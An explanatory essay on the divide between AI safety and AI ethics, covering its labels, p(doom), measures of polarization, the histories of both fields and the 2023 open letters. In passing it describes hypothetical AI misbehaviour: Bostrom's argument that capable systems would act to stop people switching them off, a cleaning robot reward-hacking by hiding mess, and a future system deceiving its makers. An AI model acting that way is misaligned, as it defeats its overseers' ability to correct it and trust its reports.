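# Doomers and Non-Doomers, AI Safety and AI Ethics: How the Divide Formed and Whether It Is Real

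## What the labels mean and what a real split would look like

People who study, build or criticise artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers matter most. Since about 2023, journalists, politicians and the participants themselves have divided the debate into camps, commonly using four labels. "AI safety" and "AI ethics" are names for research communities. An "accelerationist" wants faster AI development with little regulation. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile word for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People dispute all four labels, and they also dispute whether the camps exist in the way the labels suggest.

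### The vocabulary

AI safety is the community that grew around keeping advanced AI systems under control and preventing catastrophe. AI ethics grew, separately, around fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms of systems already in use, such as biased hiring software, deepfakes and the energy that data centres burn. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis, since both fields ask what AI does to society and how to make the outcome good. (Häggström is a mathematician who leans, by his own account, to the safety side.)

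People disagree about how much "safety" should cover. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, found a large body of safety work on immediate problems with current systems, such as whether a model withstands inputs designed to fool it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to a narrow definition on practical grounds, arguing that if the term covers only catastrophes caused by future systems, experts on present harms are excluded when governments deliberate about safety. Using the word also doesn't reveal much about a person's position. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared it to "election integrity", which everyone supports but people define differently.

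"Alignment" is the degree to which an AI system does what people want. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in the glossary of *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that "what people want" is the hard part of that definition. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), some writers treat alignment researchers as a third camp, while others place them under safety or ethics. Usage has also changed over time. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a researcher who wrote a thesis on the subject in 2021 recalls a colleague recently saying, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the colleague might have said the opposite five years earlier.

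Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in every domain. Survey researchers define AGI differently, so two surveys about AGI may cover different kinds of AI.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Bristow and colleagues note that ethics researchers also use the phrase for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and a leading critic of the AI industry, described a conflict between the two uses to Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. In 2015 Gebru asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human,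 whereas AI could.

P(doom) is a person's subjective estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. There is no standard method for making the estimate, and "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, depending on the speaker. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists all three. Two people who both say 10% may therefore have different events in mind.

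Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good with given resources. It began with global poverty, and many of its members later turned to existential risks, which made it a large source of money and recruits for AI safety. Longtermism, which is popular among them, is the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now. Critics often treat longtermism as the foundation of AI safety. Häggström, who has used longtermist arguments, now doubts that the public case needs them, because if AI could kill everyone within years, everyone now alive is at risk. For the same reason, Häggström wants people to stop calling safety "long-term" and ethics "near-term". Bristow and colleagues add that bias and inequality will not go away soon.

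"Doomer" and "accelerationist" are less stable than any of these. Zershaaneh Qureshi, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls "doomer" Silicon Valley's "lowest-status label". But *Doomers and boosters*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, uses it as a neutral heading for a group that includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced AI systems. "Accelerationist" is less insulting, partly because some people call themselves "e/acc", short for "effective accelerationist". Their critics call them "boosters".

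### Two lines, four people

These labels mix two distinctions. One is how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is, which can range from zero to near certainty. The other is research agenda, or what a person works to prevent. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), describe safety researchers as treating alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as treating it as a problem of justice. Their technical vocabularies differ accordingly. In the papers compared in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), the terms that distinguish ethics research include algorithmic bias, fairness and the management of workers by software. Those that distinguish safety research include sparse autoencoders (a tool for picking out concepts inside a neural network) and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Safety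 researchers use these tools on existing models, so the contrast between future and present describes the harm they fear better than the systems they study.

People's beliefs about AI risk tend to match what they work on. Bristow and colleagues think that how likely people consider uncontrollable AI to be is arguably one of the root differences between AI safety and AI ethics. But neither belief nor work determines the other. Someone could put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and still spend a career on biased hiring software, because that is a problem they know how to fix. Someone else could put it at 1% and work on control, because a 1% chance of everyone dying still means a great many expected deaths.

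Four well-known figures show how the distinctions come apart, with their stance on regulation added because it turns out to follow neither.

| | Catastrophe from AI | Agenda | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Almost certain | Control of future systems | Too little |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist and Turing Award winner | A serious danger | Control of future systems | Too little |
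| Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | Overblown | Harms of present systems | Too little, and companies shape it |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Overblown | Neither; build faster | Too much |

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists expert guesses of p(doom) ranging from close to 100% for Yudkowsky to 0% for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio. Bengio helped lead the warnings that followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Bengio and Yudkowsky are in the same cells of the table on agenda and regulation, but someone who thinks disaster is a serious danger can want very different things done from someone who thinks it nearly inevitable. Journalists classify Yudkowsky differently. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) lists him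 under "AI Doomers", a heading separate from AI safety. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a public-radio guide to the factions, lists him under effective altruism.

Gebru and Andreessen are the more instructive pair. "Magical machine gods don't exist", Gebru told Duran in November 2026. Andreessen's 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, argued that fears of extinction are overblown. Both also suspect self-interested motives. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that companies are bending the rules to suit themselves. Fortune (2023) reported Andreessen's warning that the regulation under discussion could "form a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors".

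Gebru and Andreessen both reject doomerism but want opposite policies. Gebru wants courts and regulators to hold AI companies liable under existing law, and in a statement published through DAIR (2023), Gebru and colleagues asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Andreessen wants everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can". Andreessen's later *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Prospect magazine quotes, attacks "tech ethics" along with the precautionary principle. So knowing only that someone "rejects doomerism" is not enough to infer what they want from a government.

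A forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, uses an imagined panel to show that alliances depend on the question. When the panel is asked whether AI threatens human existence, Gebru sides with Andreessen against Yudkowsky. When it is asked whether over-regulation is a bigger threat than under-regulation, Gebru sides with Yudkowsky against Andreessen. Häggström finds that commentators have paired safety, ethics and accelerationism in all three possible ways, each time against the remaining camp. He thought it absurd to pair safety with accelerationism against ethics until he read the critics who trace safety and accelerationism to the same futurist movements.

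### Five ways to be divided

The linguist Emily Bender, in a post that OODA Loop republished, objected to talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics as ahistorical, since a schism divides a group that was once united. Here, "split" means only how far apart people are now, whether or not they were ever together.

Political scientists have struggled for decades to define what it means for American voters to be divided. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine meanings of "polarization" and shows that any one of them can rise while another stays the same or falls. For the people who argue about AI, five questions cover most of what "divided" could mean: whether opinions cluster at two ends, whether one opinion predicts the others, whether the groups keep apart, whether they dislike each other, and whether they want opposed policies.

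Clustering means that opinions on one question pile up at two ends with few people between. It would hold if most AI researchers put p(doom) either below 1% or above 50%, and hardly anyone said 10%. Bramson and colleagues measure it by how low a histogram of answers dips between two peaks. They separate this from spread, which is the highest answer minus the lowest. Lists of famous people's p(doom) figures show only spread, since LeCun and Yudkowsky alone stretch the range from 0% to nearly 100%, whatever everybody else thinks. Only a survey of a defined population can show a dip. Field, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), surveyed AI experts and identified two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. That is a claim about clustering, so it depends on the shape of the answers and on who was in the sample.

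Sorting means that people's answers to separate questions are correlated. Suppose 100 researchers answer two questions, whether an AI catastrophe is likely and whether present harms should come first, and each question splits them 50 to 50. If 25 people hold each of the four combinations, knowing one answer doesn't help you guess the other. If all 50 who expect catastrophe deny that present harms should come first, and the other 50 hold the opposite view on both questions, you can infer either answer from the other. The totals are the same in both cases, so you can't detect sorting from totals alone. Detecting it requires asking the same people both questions and publishing how their answers combine.

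American politics shows that clustering and sorting can happen separately. *Once More Unto the Breach* (Fiorina, 2024) reports that the share of Americans who call themselves moderate has barely changed in half a century. Yet the Democratic Party had as many conservatives as liberals in 1980 and now has five liberals for each conservative. Americans sorted themselves by party without becoming more extreme. Nearly the reverse was true in the 1960s, when opinion on civil rights was bitterly polarized but the Democratic Party contained both the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents. Essays and manifestos are poor evidence of either clustering or sorting, because they show which combinations of views writers find coherent, not how many people hold them.

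Two groups are separated when their members mostly work with, cite and meet people from their own group. Safety researchers who write papers almost exclusively with other safety researchers are separated from ethics researchers, even if the two groups agree. Bramson and colleagues insist that this is not polarization of opinion, though it may cause it or result from it. Separation can be measured from records of co-authorship, citation and conference attendance. The usual measure is homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group, which has to be compared with the share expected by chance. If a fraction *s* of researchers belong to one group, the rest to another, and links form at random, the expected homophily is *s*² + (1 − *s*)². That is 50% for two equal groups but 68% when one group has four fifths of the people, even if nobody avoids the other group. High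 homophily may also reflect only different training, since a specialist in sparse autoencoders has little reason to write a paper with a sociologist of warehouse work.

Hostility is what political scientists call affective polarization. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes Democrats and Republicans who think each other hypocritical, selfish and closed-minded, and who avoid socialising across party lines. An ethics researcher who assumes, before reading any of the work, that every safety researcher is a mouthpiece for industry is hostile in this sense. Interviews and fieldwork are the best evidence of hostility, since social media over-represents people who enjoy quarrelling. Hostility need not be mutual. Häggström expected to find both sides telling each other to be quiet, but concluded that such calls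 come overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though his friendships on the safety side may have influenced his reading.

Much of the resentment rests on the distraction argument, the factual claim that talk of future catastrophe draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Experiments can test part of this claim by measuring whether reading a warning about extinction makes people care less about biased software. If it doesn't, the grievance has less basis.

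The split that matters most to a legislator is over policy. Gebru, for example, wants more legal constraint on AI companies and Andreessen wants less. The evidence for such a split is which letters people sign, which lawsuits they join and which bills they lobby for. People can have different fears without supporting opposed policies. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation* that her organisation has not focused on AI systems that improve themselves, because it studies what people experience with AI today. But she saw companies deciding too fast in both areas, and wanted developers to have more time for safety testing.

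Joint action can make people seem to agree more than they do. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon appeared at the same conference in Washington to demand restrictions on AI. Sanders asked for an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon asked for a slower pace and for cutting China off from American AI technology altogether.

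## Two research fields with separate origins, to 2022

Bender's objection to the word "schism" fits the history, because AI safety and AI ethics were never one group. Their founders came from different disciplines and worried about different kinds of machines, and the quarrel between the two fields began only around 2015.

### Safety: from superintelligence to a cleaning robot

The fear behind AI safety is nearly as old as AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that would improve itself in an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's generation expected human-level machines, and when these failed to arrive, most AI researchers moved to narrow tasks with practical uses. *Reconciliation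 Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces the two sides of the later dispute to this period, when mainstream researchers came to see talk of human-level AI as a threat to their respectability.

Yudkowsky revived the fear outside the universities. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he warned against assuming that a powerful AI would have humanlike motives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so an extremely capable system could have making paperclips as its only goal. He also argues that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and stop people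 from switching it off. A superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal could therefore destroy humanity without malice.

Baum argues that many people work on a machine that may be decades away because they start from ethics and arrive at AI later. They reason that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be far more of them than there are people alive now. Even a small chance that AI ends human history would then outweigh most present problems. Baum finds it ironic that the principle of equality that leads people to oppose racial bias also leads others, who apply it to future generations, to focus on superintelligence instead of racial bias.

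In 2016 six researchers, three of them at Google, turned these worries into problems that a machine-learning engineer could work on. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five of them:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering the mess up.
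- Scalable oversight: its owner can't check every decision, so it must learn from occasional feedback.
- Safe exploration: it should try out new mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: what it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The list does not mention superintelligence, though Roytburg and Miller connect several items to the older fears. They treat scalable oversight, for instance, as the problem of supervising something cleverer than its supervisor. In an interview that Baum cites, lead author Dario Amodei said that the problems matter for both present and future systems, and that people on both sides had praised the paper.

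Effective altruist money arrived at about the same time. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, made advanced AI a priority in 2016 because it preferred to work on developments that would "affect more people and more deeply". That year it gave about $5.5 million to start a research centre at Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million.

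### Ethics: from courtrooms to conferences

AI ethics began with software already used to make decisions about people. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The researcher Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, drew on the investigation in a *New York Times* article that year.

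*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, gave the new field a method, which was to report a program's errors separately for each group of people. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by sex and skin type, and ran them through three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The highest error rate for any program was 34.7% on darker-skinned women and 0.8% on lighter-skinned men. A single accuracy figure hides that gap, especially if the test photographs show mostly light-skinned men.

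Buolamwini and Gebru presented the paper in February 2018 at the first conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now called FAccT, which grew out of workshops that began in 2014. AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, first met the same month. AIES was the more mixed of the two, and researchers from Bostrom's institute at Oxford presented there.

The fields also explained failure differently. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers, who draw on critical theory and the social study of science, tend to blame a system that reproduces an unequal society. If a program refuses women credit limits it would grant to equally qualified men, a safety researcher might look for the error in what the program was rewarded for. An ethics researcher would also want to know who chose the lending records, who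 profits from the program, and whom the women can hold responsible.

### Attempts at a truce

People disagreed about which AI risks to worry about before either conference existed. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In a 2016 article, Crawford called the warnings of Musk and Bostrom "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". By October 2016, Baum (2016) had argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two sides had more in common than they thought.

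Baum's 2018 paper names the sides "presentists" and "futurists". The presentists include engineers like Ng who found speculation unproductive, so they are not the same group as the AI ethics community. Baum wanted to divide the field instead into "societalists", who develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. Presentist and futurist societalists could then cooperate on persuading more AI researchers to care about social effects, on technical work of the *Concrete Problems* sort, and on building expertise in government. Baum advised them to stress present-day issues, because researchers and officials respond to those. He expected some of the people recruited this way to come to care about the long term. A presentist could fairly object that this treats problems like biased sentencing software partly as a way to recruit people.

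In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh gave each side a reason to read the other's work. They argued that people worried about the long term should care about today's policies and collaborations because these may shape what comes later, and that people worried about the short term could use the first group's forecasting and contingency planning.

A year later, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" were themselves causing trouble because they combined four separate questions: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. Present-day software, for example, might entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl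 and Whittlestone placed most of their own work among these neglected mixed cases.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the two-camp picture had misled people. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, in answer to Bostrom, cited a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was over whether work on the problem today is important and likely to succeed, and they did not expect better vocabulary to settle that. They thought the trade-off between addressing extreme harms and certain ones might be a central cause of the divide, and asked researchers to state such assumptions openly.

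In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper on AI policy, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas accepted that the disagreement might last. They borrowed from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. A safety researcher might support compulsory testing because a future system could deceive its makers, and an ethics researcher might support it because a present system mistreats job applicants. The weakness of such an agreement is that the disagreement returns once the law needs detail, because somebody has to decide what the tests are for and how to divide a limited budget between them.

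Three of these four proposals had an author at an institute devoted to catastrophic or existential risk. Baum was at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, ÓhÉigeartaigh ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Prunkl worked at Bostrom's institute. The attempts at reconciliation therefore came largely from the side that the critics accused of causing the distraction, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

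### Google and the parrots

Many ethics researchers were by then preoccupied with Google. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led its ethical AI team, and in 2020 Gebru, Bender and several others wrote a paper on language models, the systems trained to predict text that now underlie chatbots. The largest of these models had grown from 8.3 billion adjustable parameters in 2019 to 1.57 trillion by early 2021. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), gave four reasons to think such models could be too big.

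"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" raised concerns about the energy used to train large models. It cited an estimate that a single, unusually expensive training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That figure was far from typical, since training BERT, a widely used Google model, took roughly as much energy as a flight across America. The paper also argued that people in the Maldives would be harmed by a warmer climate while nobody was building large models in their language.

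Another was that nobody could inspect so much text. Web data over-represents young people in rich countries and contains their prejudices, so the paper advised developers to collect only as much as they could document. The authors also thought the race to build larger models wasted research effort, because the models passed tests of understanding by manipulating the form of language without access to its meaning.

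Their last point was that people assume somebody means what a fluent text says. A language model is, in the paper's phrase, a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word sequences according to probability. They feared that bigots or recruiters for extremist groups could exploit this assumption, and that nobody would answer for what the model wrote.

The claim about understanding separated the paper most sharply from AI safety, whose central fear requires machines that become steadily more capable. The paper's other objections don't depend on that claim. Abusive text hurts its target whether or not the program understands it, and a developer who can't say what is in the training data has a problem by either field's standards.

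Shortly before Thanksgiving 2020, a Google vice-president told the team to withdraw the paper. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she spent the holiday writing a six-page reply and then received a request to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the authors' names. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had allowed only a day for internal review. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) counted 128 references in the draft. It also quoted Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, who said the company had checked his own submissions for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

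Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google refused them. On 2 December she announced that the company had forced her out. According to Time, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Desmond (2020), in *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru*, gives more weight to an email in which she described feeling "constantly dehumanized" at the company. Gebru doubted that the paper alone explained her departure and described years of conflict over the treatment of Black women.

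Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper appeared at FAccT in March and lists an author named "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". The slides for a talk Bender gave in Sweden, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2022), name Mitchell and three more collaborators who are missing from the published author list.

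By mid-December 2020 more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a protest. Bender feared a chilling effect, since many leading ethics researchers worked for large technology companies, which had the money. Gebru concluded that the companies would not regulate themselves, and called for independent research, outside oversight and protection for whistleblowers. Without these, she said, ethics teams risked doing what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work. Gebru founded DAIR to work outside the industry. Ethics researchers who drew the same lesson cared who employed an AI researcher, and safety researchers increasingly worked for companies building large models.

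### 2022: open hostility

In August 2022 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the divide to a general audience in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022). People in AI ethics and AI alignment often work on similar problems, she wrote, but they are also "two camps that sometimes stridently dislike each other" (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project, *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce*, 2022). Ethics researchers saw the alignment camp as obsessed with problems that might never arise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, partly agreed, saying that some people who work on long-term policy "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" present harms. Many alignment researchers dismissed ethics work at big companies as glorified public relations, which is close to what Mitchell had feared about her own job.

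Piper was not neutral. She worked for a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism, and she told its readers that building ever more capable systems without understanding their goals "sets us up for disaster". She wrote that concerns about present and future damage coexist more easily in climate research than in AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, suggested that this is because climate policy has known solutions, some already law, while nobody knows how to solve alignment.

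Some effective altruists wanted an alliance anyway. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, another post on the forum, called for giving Gebru and Mitchell as much support as possible after their "unfair dismissal", and in the same passage quoted Gebru expressing contempt for "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. By November 2022, Häggström recounts, he was telling an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other".

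At the end of that month, in the same week that OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wired published Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*. The cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors, had collapsed a few weeks earlier. Gebru criticised longtermism as an ideology, and she went further than Crawford, who in 2016 had accused the people warning about superintelligence of ignoring harmful systems. She accused effective altruists of helping to create such systems by funding a research agenda that set off a race to build them. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI supports part of this, and so does the career of Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, joined OpenAI and then ran Anthropic. It is more doubtful that the race needed effective altruists' money, because Google had used its own to build some of the models that the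 parrots paper criticised.

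## The open letters and replies of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop training their largest models, and the dispute Gebru had written about in Wired reached a much wider public. Four more documents followed by the end of October. People who replied to these documents usually disputed a claim about AI and also said why they thought the other side had made it.

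### March: a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had just released. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for permanent changes, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

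The letter drew its reasons from both AI safety and AI ethics. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate all the jobs and develop minds that might replace humans, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Its notes cited both "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, and everyone else saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in its first report, among them Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's page now lists 31,810. Some early signatures were false. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions a report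 that these included LeCun's and that of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began to verify signatures.

On 31 March, three days after the letter came out, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote the parrots paper, replied on DAIR's website. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021. They also agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI.

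Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell disagreed with the Future of Life Institute's open letter about which harms matter. They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and wrote that it addressed none of three existing harms: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale for the profit of a few, synthetic media was spreading and reproducing oppression, and power was concentrating in a few hands. That criticism goes too far, because the letter's first question was about propaganda, and it also proposed watermarks and objected to the power of tech leaders. But the criticism is fair on the first harm, because the letter doesn't mention who owns training data or the workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering a model's outputs.

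They also disagreed about who is responsible. The institute described laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators can't control, and it wanted to give society time to adapt. The Stochastic Parrots reply argued that the race was not preordained. It said that companies choose to run it for profit, and that people who call the product a mind are likely to blame the product instead of its builder. The two analyses still lead to several similar rules.

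| | Pause letter | Parrots authors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of where media came from | The same; people should always know when media is synthetic |
| When a system does harm | Liability for the harm | Builders answer for what their products put out |
| Inspection | Outside audits and certification | Companies disclose training data and model designs |
| Larger models | Stop training them for at least six months | No pause; regulation that shapes what companies choose to build |
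| Public money | Technical safety research | No request |
| Who should have a say | Regulators and independent experts | The people most affected, such as migrants, artists and gig workers |

Both sides could have accepted a bill based on the first three rows. They did disagree about the pause, but the Stochastic Parrots authors wrote little about whether six months would help and more about the kind of people who would ask for it. They called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" and described the institute as aligned with a vision in which enhanced posthumans colonise space. They also wrote that academics enjoying an "AI summer", a phrase from the letter, were largely beholden to Silicon Valley for money.

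Others had narrower suspicions about who would benefit from the letter. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's priorities and its story about AI benefited the institute's supporters. Musk's foundation was a major donor and gave about €3.5 million in 2021. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointed out that a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would keep OpenAI from advancing while its competitors caught up. By July Musk had founded a competitor, xAI, which makes the suspicion about him more plausible but is little evidence about the thousands of signatories who owned no AI company.

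The institute published its answers to critics on the same day as the parrots authors' reply. It called discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and damage to workers and the environment "deeply concerning", and said these problems and the risks of advanced AI were "not mutually exclusive challenges". Mitchell had complained that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and the institute suggested measuring the computation used in training. It conceded that it might be wrong to expect AGI. It did not respond to the remarks about longtermism or Musk.

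### Why people signed

The *Stochastic Parrots* authors were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed a longtermist organisation's letter. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 of the earliest signatories for *Why They're Worried* to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

Almost none of them had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many tech leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, but signed because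 the famous names would attract attention. James Koppel, a software researcher, did fear extinction, and argued that nobody should build an AI with even a 1% chance of causing it.

Many of the other signatories worried about the problems that the parrots authors had accused the letter of ignoring. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the pay and treatment of people in poor countries who moderate online content. Others feared misinformation, job losses and the power of a few companies. Very few mentioned environmental harm, one of the parrots paper's main objections to large models.

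The sample is small, and signatories who disliked the letter's argument may have been keener to explain themselves than those who simply agreed with it. Even so, the replies show that some people signed without sharing the institute's philosophy. Struckman and Kupiec complained that commentators had discussed Musk and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and put everyone else into a generic "letter supporter" bucket.

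### May: one sentence on extinction

On 15 May, the Oxford researchers Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) responded to the pause letter and to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had begun to warn about the technology. They urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Two weeks later, Hinton was the first signatory of a much shorter text.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no remedy and does not assign responsibility to anyone. The center, a San Francisco nonprofit, explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared the concern.

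Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the day of release, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Bengio, Russell and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, signed in both March and May, and other people signed only once:

- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed in May. Meyer (2023) listed him first among the leading players who had sat out the March letter. The obvious difference is that the March letter would have stopped work on his company's next model, and the May sentence required nothing of it.
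- Yudkowsky had refused to sign in March, because he thought that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He told Fast Company that the May sentence sounds true whether you think the problem is more or less under control or expect AGI to kill everyone by default. "That's a tent large enough to include me", he wrote.
- Bruce Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, explained that he had signed without believing that AI threatens human extinction. Schneier, a security expert, thought that AI deserved the same serious attention as pandemics and nuclear war, without panic, and had read the sentence that way. Headlines about extinction surprised him.

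Schneier and Yudkowsky both signed the one-sentence statement despite holding nearly opposite views on the chance of extinction, so a signature doesn't show how likely the signatory thought extinction was. The statement is only about what should be a priority.

A reply published the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It pointed out that a pandemic was still going on, that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that the statement left out climate change. It also argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments.

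Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had partly answered this in the press release, saying that few people thought about pandemics before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. A risk that is some way off can still be urgent if preparing for it takes years. The release also called it crucial to address the harms people already suffer from AI.

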